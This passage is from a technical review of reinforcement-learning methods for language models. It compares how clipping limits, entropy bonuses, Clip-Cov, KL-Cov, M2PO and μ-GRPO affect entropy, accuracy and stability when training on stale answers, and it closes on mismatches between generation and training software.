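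The experiments provide stronger evidence than the theorem. Three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct used random rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn, so any consistent change in entropy had to come from the algorithm. Entropy fell with the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the probability ratio. Tightening the lower limit or loosening the upper one raised entropy, and the opposite changes lowered it. Entropy also fell under random rewards in Llama and Olmo models.

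They also tested the effect with AdamW and real rewards. After one update of Qwen2.5-3B, they copied the weights and the optimiser's state, then ran the second update from that copy with neither limit, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, and both. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and adding the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. The upper limit's effect was two to three times as large, so symmetric limits lower entropy overall.

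Informative rewards can lower entropy further. Removing the upper limit made entropy rise under random rewards. Under real rewards, entropy still fell, but by less than with the limit in place.

### More updates strengthen the effect

Jin and colleagues varied the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Each batch had 256 problems, with 16 answers of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. The table compares four other clipping settings with the usual limits and four updates per batch. The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

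| Limits on the ratio | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.80 to 1.20 (usual) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| none | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | **0.539** | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Every change moved entropy in the direction that Park and colleagues' analysis predicts. A tighter lower limit raised entropy, and a looser one lowered it slightly. Removing both limits had a modest effect because they have opposing effects on entropy. Raising the upper limit while keeping the lower one had by far the largest effect and took entropy above the untrained model's 0.37.

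In the earlier comparison of one, two and four updates per batch, more updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits and rise faster under an upper limit of 1.28. Whether entropy fell or rose therefore depended on the limits, and staleness amplified the change.

The clip has no effect on the first update on each batch, so two runs that make only one update per batch should behave alike under either clip setting, apart from chance. The clip limits can make runs differ only through later updates, which use answers that are one to three updates old.

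The experiment does not isolate staleness either. Four updates at the same learning rate can move the policy up to four times as far per batch, which also speeds up the ordinary effect of the reward on entropy. The extra updates lowered entropy even without clipping. The four-update run with no clip ended with an entropy of 0.067, compared with 0.118 for the single-update run, where the usual clip limits had no effect.

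With the usual limits, extra updates raised the training reward but hardly changed average accuracy. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (Pass@64) fell, mainly on the larger benchmarks. Going from one update to four lowered Pass@64 from 96.8% to 90.8% on MATH-500 and from 64.3% to 55.5% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, Pass@64 rose from 50% to 57%. The model may have fitted its training problems more closely while losing some of its alternative approaches to new problems.

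Jin and colleagues repeated the runs on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the usual limits. More updates again lowered entropy, from 0.136 to 0.050 and 0.038. This time average accuracy fell clearly, from 26.0% to 22.3% and 21.4%, with most of the loss on one benchmark, AMC 2023. Pass@64 rose from 53.7% to 57.4% in both multi-update runs, so lower entropy did not coincide with fewer solved problems as it had in the first model.

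Entropy can also fall without stale data. In runs with one update per batch, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 616 problems instead of about 17,000 reduced the final entropy from 0.118 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so raising their probability concentrates the distribution, while lowering it spreads probability to other tokens. To test this, they made four updates per batch and left out all tokens with negative advantages in one run and all tokens with positive advantages in another. Final entropy was 0.015 without the negative-advantage tokens and 0.88 without the positive-advantage tokens, compared with 0.03 and 2.18 for Llama.

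The explanation for these results is incomplete. Averaged over all possible answers, pushing up correct answers moves a fresh policy in the same direction as pushing down incorrect ones, because pushing up all answers equally would change nothing. The two runs must therefore have diverged because of something this average leaves out, such as the limited number of sampled answers, the later updates on each batch, or the clip.

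The result also suggests a way to control entropy. Jin and colleagues gave tokens with positive advantages a weight between 0 and 1. At each step, they raised the weight by 0.05 if entropy was above 0.2 and lowered it by 0.05 if entropy was below 0.2. Entropy ended at 0.187, and average accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO with four updates.

### Raising the upper limit

The simplest common remedy is to raise the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in 2025 as part of an open-source training system. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128, rather than 0.012, before it loses its gradient. Cui and colleagues found that the tokens admitted by the higher limit have an average covariance of about −0.03, so these tokens raise entropy slightly.

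This setting performed best in *LORE*, where it also beat an entropy bonus. The evidence from mathematics is less clear. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the higher limit helped early on, but training then became unstable and performance levelled off and declined. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen run, Pass@64 was 2.5 points higher than with the usual limits, but average accuracy was one point lower.

Park and colleagues removed the upper limit entirely while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over three runs, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced the two figures to 50.2% and 35.6%, though these results varied a lot between runs.

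Raising the limit on the probability ratio doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can go from falling to rising uncontrollably. The limit is also the same for common and rare tokens, so some researchers instead limit how much the whole distribution changes.

### Bonuses that can run away

An entropy bonus adds α × H to the objective, which favours a more spread-out distribution. The coefficient α is hard to choose. Cui and colleagues found that 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode, while 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods. In Jin and colleagues' runs, 0.001 reduced the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training.

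An entropy bonus can look safe for a long time before it fails. *LORE* combined one with repeated updates on the same answers. Entropy declined gently at first, but once it fell below a certain level, the bonus grew until it outweighed the main GRPO objective. Entropy then rose sharply and training collapsed. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) notes that earlier work had not explained when and why such bonuses fail for language models.

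He et al. designed the adaptive bonus for the Skywork models to avoid choosing a fixed coefficient. It applies only when entropy is below a target. At each step the stored coefficient c changes by a small amount β:

- if entropy is below the target, c increases by β and the bonus uses it;
- if entropy is at or above the target, c decreases by β and the bonus is switched off.

The coefficient c grows during a long period of low entropy and shrinks afterwards. This feedback can overshoot because c keeps growing until entropy has recovered.

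With four updates per batch, Jin and colleagues had better results than He and colleagues. They set the target entropy to 0.37, the untrained model's entropy. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, ending at 0.31. Average accuracy was 45.4% and Pass@64 was 73.8%, both slightly higher than without the bonus. With a target of 0.2, accuracy was only 43.1%. Jin and colleagues started from a different model than He and colleagues, and its answers were much shorter, so the results don't show that four updates are generally safe with this bonus.

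Developers can also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, this penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Instead of acting on every token, Cui and colleagues proposed restricting only the few with the largest covariance. They give each sampled token the score

(ln p − batch average of ln p) × (A − batch average of A)

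At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Two methods use these scores. *Clip-Cov* randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5 and removes their gradients. It selects 0.02% of the batch, or 400 tokens in a batch of two million. *KL-Cov* keeps the gradients of the highest-scoring tokens (the top 0.2% in the 7B model and the top 0.02% in a 32B model) but adds a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy.

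The scores are only loosely related to the theorem because they compare sampled tokens from different positions and problems, whereas the theorem compares all possible tokens at one position.

A high score can come from a likely token in a correct answer or a rare token in an incorrect one, but scores of the first kind seldom reach 1. Log-probabilities are never above 0, so if their average is −0.37, about the level of an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a token can exceed the average by at most 0.37. With eight answers per group, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, the advantage is at most 2.65, so the score of such a token is at most about 0.98. A token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58 scores about 2.5. At this level of entropy, Clip-Cov would therefore mostly stop updates from making rare tokens in incorrect answers even rarer, as the lower clipping limit does. Yu and colleagues also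 found that a small share of tokens accounted for more of the positive covariance in failed answers than in successful ones.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods with eight updates on each batch. The table gives the plain averages of their seven benchmark scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28 | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
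| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 1.3 points and are higher for KL-Cov than for Clip-Cov on the smaller model. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing the runs with that open-source training library, repeats the printed averages. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on either set of averages, by a much wider margin on the larger model. KL-Cov also kept entropy at more than ten times the level where it settled under GRPO, and its entropy curves were steadier than Clip-Cov's.

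Jin and colleagues found much smaller differences on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. They also added a control that removed the gradients of the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chose the tokens at random from those with positive advantages.

| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
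| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |

Choosing tokens by covariance raised entropy more than random removal did, but it made no difference to average accuracy. Clip-Cov had the best Pass@64 in this comparison. Small differences mean little, because each row comes from a single run and the scores are from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, itself one of the five benchmarks.

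*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training, reports that Clip-Cov worked for a model that acts over several steps, after other attempts to control entropy had failed. Entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 over a full run, and accuracy on simpler questions improved.

Clip-Cov does not guarantee stability, however. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six training objectives, it gave the best average accuracy on the 3B model but failed on the 7B one. Within 400 training steps, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2%, and it never recovered. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

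Clip-Cov could do little to reverse this failure because nearly every answer was wrong, which left most updates with no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. This was one run with one seed, so it doesn't show how often such a failure happens.

### Entropy is a poor guide to accuracy

Cui and colleagues originally saw entropy as a resource that the policy trades for accuracy. In runs without entropy control, they fitted accuracy R to entropy H with

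R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training problems. Accuracy then reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy is exhausted. Across 11 models, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted their final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

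The fit is useful for forecasting similar runs, but it doesn't show that running out of entropy stops the improvement. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a simple curve can relate them even if something else limits accuracy. Cui and colleagues also found no link between entropy and performance in runs where they controlled entropy, and Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus improved accuracy while keeping entropy close to its starting level.

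The correlation even changes sign between models. The rank correlation between entropy and results on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy may better predict whether a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Across 15 combinations of clipping limits that Park and colleagues tested on a 3B model, entropy correlated strongly with success in at least one of 32 attempts but not with average accuracy. The results for Llama with extra updates show that even this relation does not always hold.

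Yu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of methods, although they used one seed per setting and trained only a small set of added weights. None of the six objectives was best on every measure at both model sizes, and the objectives ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. With GTPO, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the 3B model still reached 61% on MATH-500 and the 7B model reached 71%.

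One reason is that average entropy mixes correct and incorrect answers. If a share q of the answers is correct, the average is

H = q × H(correct) + (1 − q) × H(incorrect)

Incorrect answers had higher entropy per token than correct ones in all 12 final models compared. If the values were 0.2 for correct answers and 0.4 for incorrect ones, and the model learned to give correct answers 70% of the time instead of 30%, the logged average entropy would fall from 0.34 to 0.26 even though neither kind of answer had become less varied.

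A more direct measure is the number of different correct methods the model still uses. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by their main mathematical strategy and found that the range of strategies had narrowed somewhat in every trained model they could assess. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, but the researchers describe this link as exploratory.

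## Training on answers hundreds of updates old

Ratio clipping removes few gradients when answers are only a few updates old, and its main side effect is on entropy. When answers are hundreds of updates old, it removes enough gradients to slow learning. Turning clipping off restores fast learning for a while, but then the model collapses. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (*Prosperity before Collapse*, 2025) and Tian and colleagues each looked for a rule that keeps the useful gradients and drops the destabilising ones. With these rules, their models learned about as well from very old answers as ordinary GRPO did from nearly fresh ones, although other researchers have had less success with one of the methods.

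### What the clip discards

Zheng and colleagues kept the sampling policy a fixed number of updates behind the current one. They used each batch for four updates, so with a lag of 256 the answers were between 256 and 259 updates old. Even the run they call on-policy used answers up to three updates old. In the lag-256 run, the untrained model wrote all the answers for the first 256 updates, because no copy 256 updates old existed yet.

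Qwen2.5-Math-7B was first trained with ordinary GRPO at lags of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 updates. With longer lags, accuracy rose more slowly and ended lower. Removing the clip at a lag of 256 raised accuracy well above that of the clipped run, in some cases matching the run with nearly fresh answers, before training collapsed. The old answers therefore contained a useful signal that the clipped run was not using.

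The researchers examined 90 million training tokens from between updates 800 and 1,200 to see what the clip removed. The further a token's importance ratio was from 1, the higher the entropy tended to be at its position. This is partly because the probability of an already likely token can't rise much. The clip most often removed some formatting marks and words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which tend to begin a step of reasoning.

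Zheng and colleagues conclude that clipping hurts because these high-entropy tokens are the most informative ones. The run without a clip restored the gradients of all clipped tokens at once, so it shows that some of them were valuable but not whether those were the high-entropy ones.

### M2PO limits the average, not each token

Their method, M2PO (second-moment trust policy optimisation), replaces the fixed interval for each token with a limit on the whole batch. It needs a measure of how far the two policies have drifted apart. A common choice is a simple estimate of the KL divergence from the sampled tokens:

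KL estimate = −average of ln ρ

The terms can be positive or negative, so a token that has become much more likely can cancel one that has become much less likely. M2PO squares the terms before averaging:

M₂ = average of (ln ρ)²

No term can now be negative, and large deviations count disproportionately.

Like the clip, M2PO only restricts tokens whose probability has already moved in the direction of the update, which means a ratio above 1 with a positive advantage or below 1 with a negative one. The masking loop works as follows:

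1. Collect all such tokens in the batch and calculate their M₂.
2. If M₂ is 0.04 or less, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the gradient of the token with the largest (ln ρ)², leave it out of the average and return to step 2.

All remaining tokens keep their full gradient, weighted by their ratio.

Take a batch of five tokens:

| Token | Advantage | Ratio | ln ρ | (ln ρ)² | Ordinary clip | M2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
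| A | positive | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.480 | removed | removed |
| B | negative | 0.55 | −0.598 | 0.357 | removed | removed |
| C | positive | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.050 | removed | **kept** |
| D | negative | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.011 | kept | kept |
| E | positive | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.050 | kept | kept |

The logarithms add up to −0.010, so the KL estimate is only 0.002, although one token's probability has doubled and another's has fallen by almost half. M₂ over all five tokens is 0.19.

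Token E has moved against its update, so the loop leaves it alone. The other four average 0.225, which is above 0.04, so the loop removes A. The remaining three average 0.139, so it removes B. C and D average 0.030, so the loop stops. The ordinary clip with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would also have removed C.

A threshold of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ln ρ of ±0.2, or ratios of about 0.82 and 1.22, which is close to the usual clipping interval. But most ratios in a real batch are very close to 1, so a few can be extreme. If 99% of the restricted tokens had a ratio of exactly 1, the other 1% could all have a ratio of 7.4 without the loop removing any of them.

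Zheng and colleagues also prove that if all ratios lie between 1/R and R, the average of (ρ − 1)² is at most R² × M₂. For R = 5 and M₂ = 0.04, this gives a loose bound of 1. The theorem applies to the actual distance between the policies, but the loop only leaves tokens out of the calculation, so a removed token's ratio can still move further, as it can with the clip. M₂ also shares the clip's weakness of giving little weight to changes in likely tokens. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 adds only 0.045, although 19% of the total probability moves to other tokens.

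### Results with a lag of 256

On Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary clipping removed 1.22% of tokens at a lag of 256 updates. M2PO removed 0.06%, close to the 0.05% that GRPO removed with nearly fresh answers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, M2PO reduced the share from 0.66% to 0.02%.

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, lag 0–3 | GRPO, lag 256–259 | M2PO, lag 256–259 |
|---|---|---|---|
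| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | **49.3%** | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO with old answers beat GRPO with nearly fresh ones on five of the six models. The two setups differ in method as well as in lag, so this doesn't show that old answers are better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that even a delay of up to three updates may hurt GRPO. On the 1.7B model, GRPO with nearly fresh answers did clip more tokens than M2PO with old ones.

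In a cleaner test, Zheng and colleagues used the same method, M2PO, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B at lags of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 updates. Longer lags slowed the early gains slightly, but all five runs ended at nearly the same accuracy. On this model at least, the lag did little harm once the clip was removed.

M2PO performed about equally well across a broad range of thresholds. Accuracy dropped when the threshold was extremely small, and training collapsed when it was very large. Several other alternatives to the clip, including CISPO, mostly broke down early at this lag on the Llama model.

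The researchers tested each model every 200 updates and reported the scores of the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks. This selection favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates, and it would conceal a late decline. The reward and accuracy curves for the 32B model show no such decline for M2PO, so the selection mainly makes small differences in the table less reliable.

### One sampler for 1,024 updates

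Tian and colleagues froze the sampling policy for 1,024 updates at a time. In each stage, the frozen policy first generated eight answers to each of 32,768 problems, about 262,000 in all. The model then trained on these answers, using 32 problems per update, before the researchers copied its new weights to the sampler. Four such stages made up a run of 4,096 updates. In the standard runs, they refreshed the sampler every four updates.

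Tian and colleagues found the same dilemma as Zheng and colleagues. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping removed more and more of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gradients, and its accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly but collapsed partway through the run. A lower limit of 0 never takes effect, so clipping never stops the updates from making tokens in below-average answers less likely.

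This also happened before the collapse. The average ratio of tokens in below-average answers dropped sharply in the runs that failed but stayed close to 1 in the stable ones. The sampler was frozen, so it kept producing the kinds of wrong answers that the current policy had already learned to avoid, and each update made them even less likely.

### Five masking tests

To find out which gradients caused the damage, Tian and colleagues defined a *trigger* as a token in a below-average answer whose ratio has fallen below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. At that threshold, a token that the sampling policy chose 20% of the time becomes a trigger when its probability drops below 0.002%. They then trained with limits of 0 and 5 and removed different sets of gradients from the answers that contained a trigger.

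| Gradients removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | collapse |
| Only the triggers | **collapse** |
| Everything after the first trigger | stable |
| Everything after the first trigger except later triggers | **stable** |
| The whole answer | stable |

The two results in bold show that the damage came from tokens whose own ratios were not extreme. Removing the triggers did not help, but removing the ordinary tokens after the first trigger prevented the damage, even when the triggers were kept.

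The successful masks also removed far more gradients, which might explain their success. In the first stage of later runs on the same model, removing everything after the first trigger took out 13.4% of all tokens, and sparing the later triggers reduced this only to 11.7%, so triggers are a small minority of the removed tokens. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from below-average answers would show whether the position of the removed tokens matters or only their number.

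### Why a token's own ratio misses the danger

Tian and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO lacks a prefix correction. It weights each token by that token's own probability ratio and does not account for how rarely the current policy would generate the tokens before it.

Suppose a below-average answer begins with a token c, followed by a token h:

| | Sampling policy | Current policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
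| Probability of c | 0.20 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Probability of h after c | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Probability of c then h | 0.18 | 0.000009 | 0.00005 |

In a million answers, the sampling policy would begin 200,000 with token c, and the current policy about 10. Token c is a trigger, but removing it makes no difference because GRPO has already made its gradient negligible by multiplying it by 0.00005. Token h has a ratio of exactly 1, so it keeps its full gradient, and no limit on single-token ratios would remove it. If its ratio included the prefix, its weight would be 0.00005, so GRPO weights it 20,000 times too heavily.

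The update then lowers the probability of h in a situation that the current policy almost never reaches. This can do harm only because the model uses the same weights everywhere, so lowering the probability of an ordinary token after c can also lower it in answers that the model does write.

Tian and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about the Pearson chi-square divergence, a measure of distance that averages the squared relative difference between two distributions. If such tokens make up a share m of the training data and the current policy reaches them at most r times as often as the sampling policy, the divergence is at least

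m(1 − r)² / r

For m = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, this is about 100. The result depends on the direction of the comparison, and in the opposite direction the same tokens contribute only about 0.01. The theorem shows that the prefixes can be badly mismatched while every retained token has a normal ratio. It does not show that this mismatch causes collapse; the evidence for that comes from the masking tests.

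### μ-GRPO

The resulting method, μ-GRPO, widens ordinary GRPO's clipping limits to 0 and 5. At every update, it also drops the whole of any below-average answer that contains a token with a ratio below 10⁻⁴. This removes more than the masking tests showed was necessary, but it is simpler and made no clear difference to accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0% with this method, against 47.6% and 47.9% with the two narrower masks.

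Both changes matter. Accuracy on this model fell to 43.6% without an upper limit, while limits between 3 and 10 all gave more than 47%. This shows that the weights for above-average answers also need a limit. Otherwise, a token that becomes more likely also gets a larger weight, which can make it more likely still. A trigger threshold of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 45.2%, probably because it discarded too many harmless answers.

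The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the total training time on four H200 processors. DeepSeek-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model.

| Model | GRPO, refresh every 4 | GRPO, every 1,024 | M2PO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 21.4%, 21.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
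| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 46.8%, 20.2 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 28.1%, 24.2 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | **50.3%**, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 50.1%, 49.7 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 67.8%, 68.3 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and lost about two points on Qwen3-8B. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, these are the best checkpoints on the test benchmarks, so the differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The gap to plain GRPO with the same long stages is much larger, at between 4 and 8 points.

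The paper's summary reports a speed-up of around two times, but full runs were only 1.53 times as fast on average. Qwen3-8B, the only model that lost accuracy, raised that average with a speed-up of 2.25 times, while the other four models averaged 1.35. On DeepSeek-7B, μ-GRPO reached the accuracy of standard GRPO 2.2 times as fast, but it completed all 4,096 updates only 1.2 times as fast.

Some of the time saved on Qwen3-8B probably had a cause other than refreshing the sampler less often. Outside the generation phase, μ-GRPO saved 18.9 hours on this model but only 1.5 hours on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though that model is almost as large and μ-GRPO avoided the same number of switches between generation and training on both. Shorter answers would explain the difference, because they take less time to generate and to train on.

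The share of tokens that μ-GRPO dropped also followed a different pattern on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO dropped 15.2% of tokens in the first stage and less than 0.4% in each later one. On Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 3.8% to 0.8% and then rose to 2.8% and 4.7%, so the policy was again making sampled tokens extremely unlikely towards the end of training. The high share at the start on most models suggests a shorter first stage might help, since an untrained model's answers go out of date quickly, but all the stages in these runs had the same length.

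### A constant lag is not a frozen sampler

The two designs are easy to confuse because both involve hundreds of updates. Under Zheng and colleagues' constant lag, the answers are always about equally old, but the policy that writes them keeps improving. In a frozen stage, one policy writes all the answers, and their age rises from zero to 1,023 updates, averaging about 512.

The difference matters most for mistakes that the model has already corrected. Suppose it stops using a faulty method at update 300. With a constant lag of 256, that method disappears from the training answers at about update 556. With a sampler frozen from update 0 to 1,024, it keeps appearing for more than 700 updates after the model stopped using it, and each time the update makes it less likely. A frozen stage is therefore more prone to the very low ratios that Tian and colleagues found before a collapse. However,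 its first 256 updates use fresher answers than any update in a run with a constant lag of 256 after the start-up period.

A long frozen stage lets engineers generate all the answers at once and free the memory that training would otherwise occupy. A constant lag removes the wait for new answers in an asynchronous system, but the sampler still needs new weights regularly. Tian and colleagues also tested μ-GRPO in such a system, copying the weights to the sampler every four updates and allowing answers up to 1,024 updates old. Accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO with a maximum lag of four, and the share of time that the training processors spent waiting fell from 24.2% to 0.6%. Because 1,024 was only an upper limit, the typical answer may have been much fresher.

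How long a sampler can stay frozen varies between experiments. Tian and colleagues changed the length of the stages on Qwen2.5-Math-7B while keeping the total at 4,096 updates:

| Updates per stage | Number of stages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 47.3% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 48.0% |
| 2,048 | 2 | 46.1% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 45.7% |

Even the run that learned only from the untrained model's answers came within 1.6 points of standard GRPO. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* reports tighter limits. With plain GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy hardly changed as the frozen stage grew from 8 to 64 updates, then dropped from about 43% to 39% at 128. In a separate test with one fixed set of answers, three of four methods reached their best score after 240 updates and had declined by update 400. These included the paper's own method, which doesn't use importance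 ratios.

### Are old answers as informative as fresh ones?

The M2PO paper claims that stale data can be as informative as fresh data if the algorithm uses it properly. In a blog post about the work, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) omit this condition and write that "stale data is as informative as on-policy data".

The best support comes from runs that change only the age of the answers, rather than from comparisons with standard GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, M2PO reached nearly the same accuracy at every lag, and μ-GRPO scored 47.7% when it refreshed the sampler every four updates and 48.0% with a refresh every 1,024. Both results come from this one model, which its developers had already specialised in mathematics.

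Other researchers have found that M2PO loses more accuracy, even with much fresher answers. Xu and colleagues tested it at a lag of 16. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, tested it in an asynchronous system on ordinary mathematics problems and on problems that the model solved over several turns by running code. In the mathematics runs, they aimed to keep the answers within about eight updates of the current policy.

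| Test | Synchronous | Asynchronous, no correction | Asynchronous, M2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct with code | 45.1% | 29.2% | 39.1% |

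M2PO helped in every case but stayed 2 to 6 points below synchronous training. Both groups tested it as a rival to their own methods, and some settings differed from the original ones. Xu and colleagues, for example, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1 and kept a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and colleagues compared the best results within 300 training steps, which might be too early to judge a method that starts slowly. M2PO did better in Tian and colleagues' tests, scoring no more than 1.5 points below standard GRPO on any of the five models. Its success evidently depends on details of the setup that nobody has isolated yet.

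The claim is also limited to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which Zheng and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues all used, with at most a brief warm-up. Drift depends on the size of the updates as well as their number, so a tolerance of 256 updates does not carry over to other learning rates. The learning rate alone does not explain the stability, however. Multiplying the refresh interval by the learning rate gives a value for 1,024 updates at 10⁻⁶ that is 400 times the highest stable value in Song and colleagues' Llama runs.

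Adjusting the step size may also help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2-1.5B on school-level word problems with a lag of 12 updates. Capping or masking the ratios did not prevent eventual collapse. Their method lowers the learning rate when a few answers dominate the batch, and also subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce noise. It stayed stable at lags up to at least 128 updates and matched synchronous training.

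Outside mathematics, the evidence is limited but encouraging. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems, starting from a score of 8.2% on LiveCodeBench. Standard GRPO raised the score to 39.3% in 98.9 hours, and μ-GRPO raised it to 38.6% in 45.7 hours. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different objective that treats old answers as normal instead of correcting for their age. The resulting model matched DeepCoder, a public programming model, on LiveCodeBench with a third as many training answers, and the method worked with lags of more than 400 updates. M2PO's multi-turn results are less encouraging, since its loss was largest there.

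Old answers are also limited to what the older policy could write, and no weighting or masking can change that. Suppose that policy solved a hard problem 1% of the time and the current one solves it 20% of the time. A group of eight old answers then includes a correct one in about 8% of cases, compared with 83% for fresh answers, and a group without one gives GRPO no learning signal. For a problem whose success rate has risen from 50% to 98%, 99% of old groups contain both right and wrong answers, compared with only 15% of fresh ones. The old groups still produce large updates, even though the model can already solve the problem. Stale data should therefore do the least harm when training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and the most when the model has to learn to solve problems it could almost never solve at the start.

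## When the generation and training software disagree

The training-inference mismatch usually makes even an answer that is zero updates old slightly off-policy, and it can make training collapse without any staleness. Developers can compensate by reweighting or discarding the affected tokens and answers, or they can make the generation and training software compute matching token probabilities.

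### How identical weights give different probabilities

Generation programs such as vLLM and SGLang write many answers quickly, while training programs such as FSDP and Megatron compute gradients. In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0.

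The main cause is rounding. Most developers train language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but few digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding each time, 1.003 rounds back to 1 both times, so the result is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

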